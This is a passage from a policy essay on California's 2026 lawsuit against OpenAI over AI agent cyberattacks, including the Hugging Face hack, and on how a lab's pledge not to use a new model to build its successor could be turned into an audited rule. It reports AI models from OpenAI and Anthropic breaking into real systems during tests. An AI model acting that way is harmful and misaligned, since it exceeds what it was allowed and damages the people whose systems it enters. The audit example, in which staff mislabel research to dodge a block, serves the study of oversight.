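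Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying its experimental tests were strictly controlled. The office calls the attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says the company answered state subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

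OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, which supports a wider law but does not rebut the claim about what OpenAI told the public.

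Bonta wants the court to order monitoring and secure test environments. He also seeks any profits from the practices he calls risky, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each user the company had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalties would total $2.5 billion. A court order about test environments could matter more than either sum, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys it.

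Lawsuits are a slow way to enforce pledges. This one came four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models and perhaps the systems in question. The lawsuit may also lead companies to promise less, because lawyers will prefer vague public statements if only precise ones can become evidence of deception. A law that requires laboratories to publish specific commitments would remove the advantage of being vague.

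### One pledge from wording to published check

Suppose a laboratory's chief executive writes, "Our next model will not help to build its successor until we know that it is safe." Before he publishes this, his safety researchers and lawyers turn it into a rule: "For 30 days after the last training step of a frontier model, no account may use it for research on later models, except for listed kinds of safety work."

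They define a frontier model as one that scores higher than any model already in internal use, on an index that an outside evaluator calculates. If the RL team resumes training, the 30 days start again. An earlier checkpoint from the same run counts as the same model, which closes the most obvious loophole.

In one design, the head of infrastructure is responsible for the rule because she controls the accounts. She blocks every research account by default. A safety officer who reports to the board can unblock an account for a listed purpose, and that permission expires after 30 days. The officer has her own staff and a reserved share of chips, so safety projects don't have to borrow either from the team that wants to build the next model. Internal auditors check a sample of the non-research accounts for mislabelled research.

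The model finishes training on 1 March. By 31 March, researchers have run 2,000 jobs on it under exemptions. The evaluator, who is paid from a pooled fund, receives the complete scheduler log and chooses 280 jobs at random. If at least 1% of the 2,000 were improper, she would have about a 95% chance of finding one or more.

She finds four improper jobs, all from a project labelled "robustness" that was improving the training code for the next model. This suggests about 29 improper jobs in total, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 70. An engineer then tells her in a private interview that a team leader recommended the label because it avoided the block. The engineer has broken no rule, because the company's written contact rules allow staff to discuss exemptions freely. A message in the project's records confirms the engineer's account.

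The company asks to make three redactions to the draft report. The referee lets it remove the project's name and replace the exact number of chips with a range, but not delete the team leader's advice. On 30 April, 60 days after training ended, the evaluator publishes the number of jobs, the size of her sample, the four breaches and her estimate of the total. She adds that the two redactions did not affect her conclusions.

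The board receives the same report without redactions. Under a penalty the company wrote into the rule in advance, the wait for its next frontier model grows from 30 days to 45, and the safety officer cancels the project's exemption. If the company then told the public it had fully kept the rule, the Attorney General would have a specific false statement to investigate.

The chief executive would still have to correct his original statement. He promised that the laboratory would wait until it knew the model was safe, but the evaluator has checked whether researchers waited 30 days, which the laboratory can measure.
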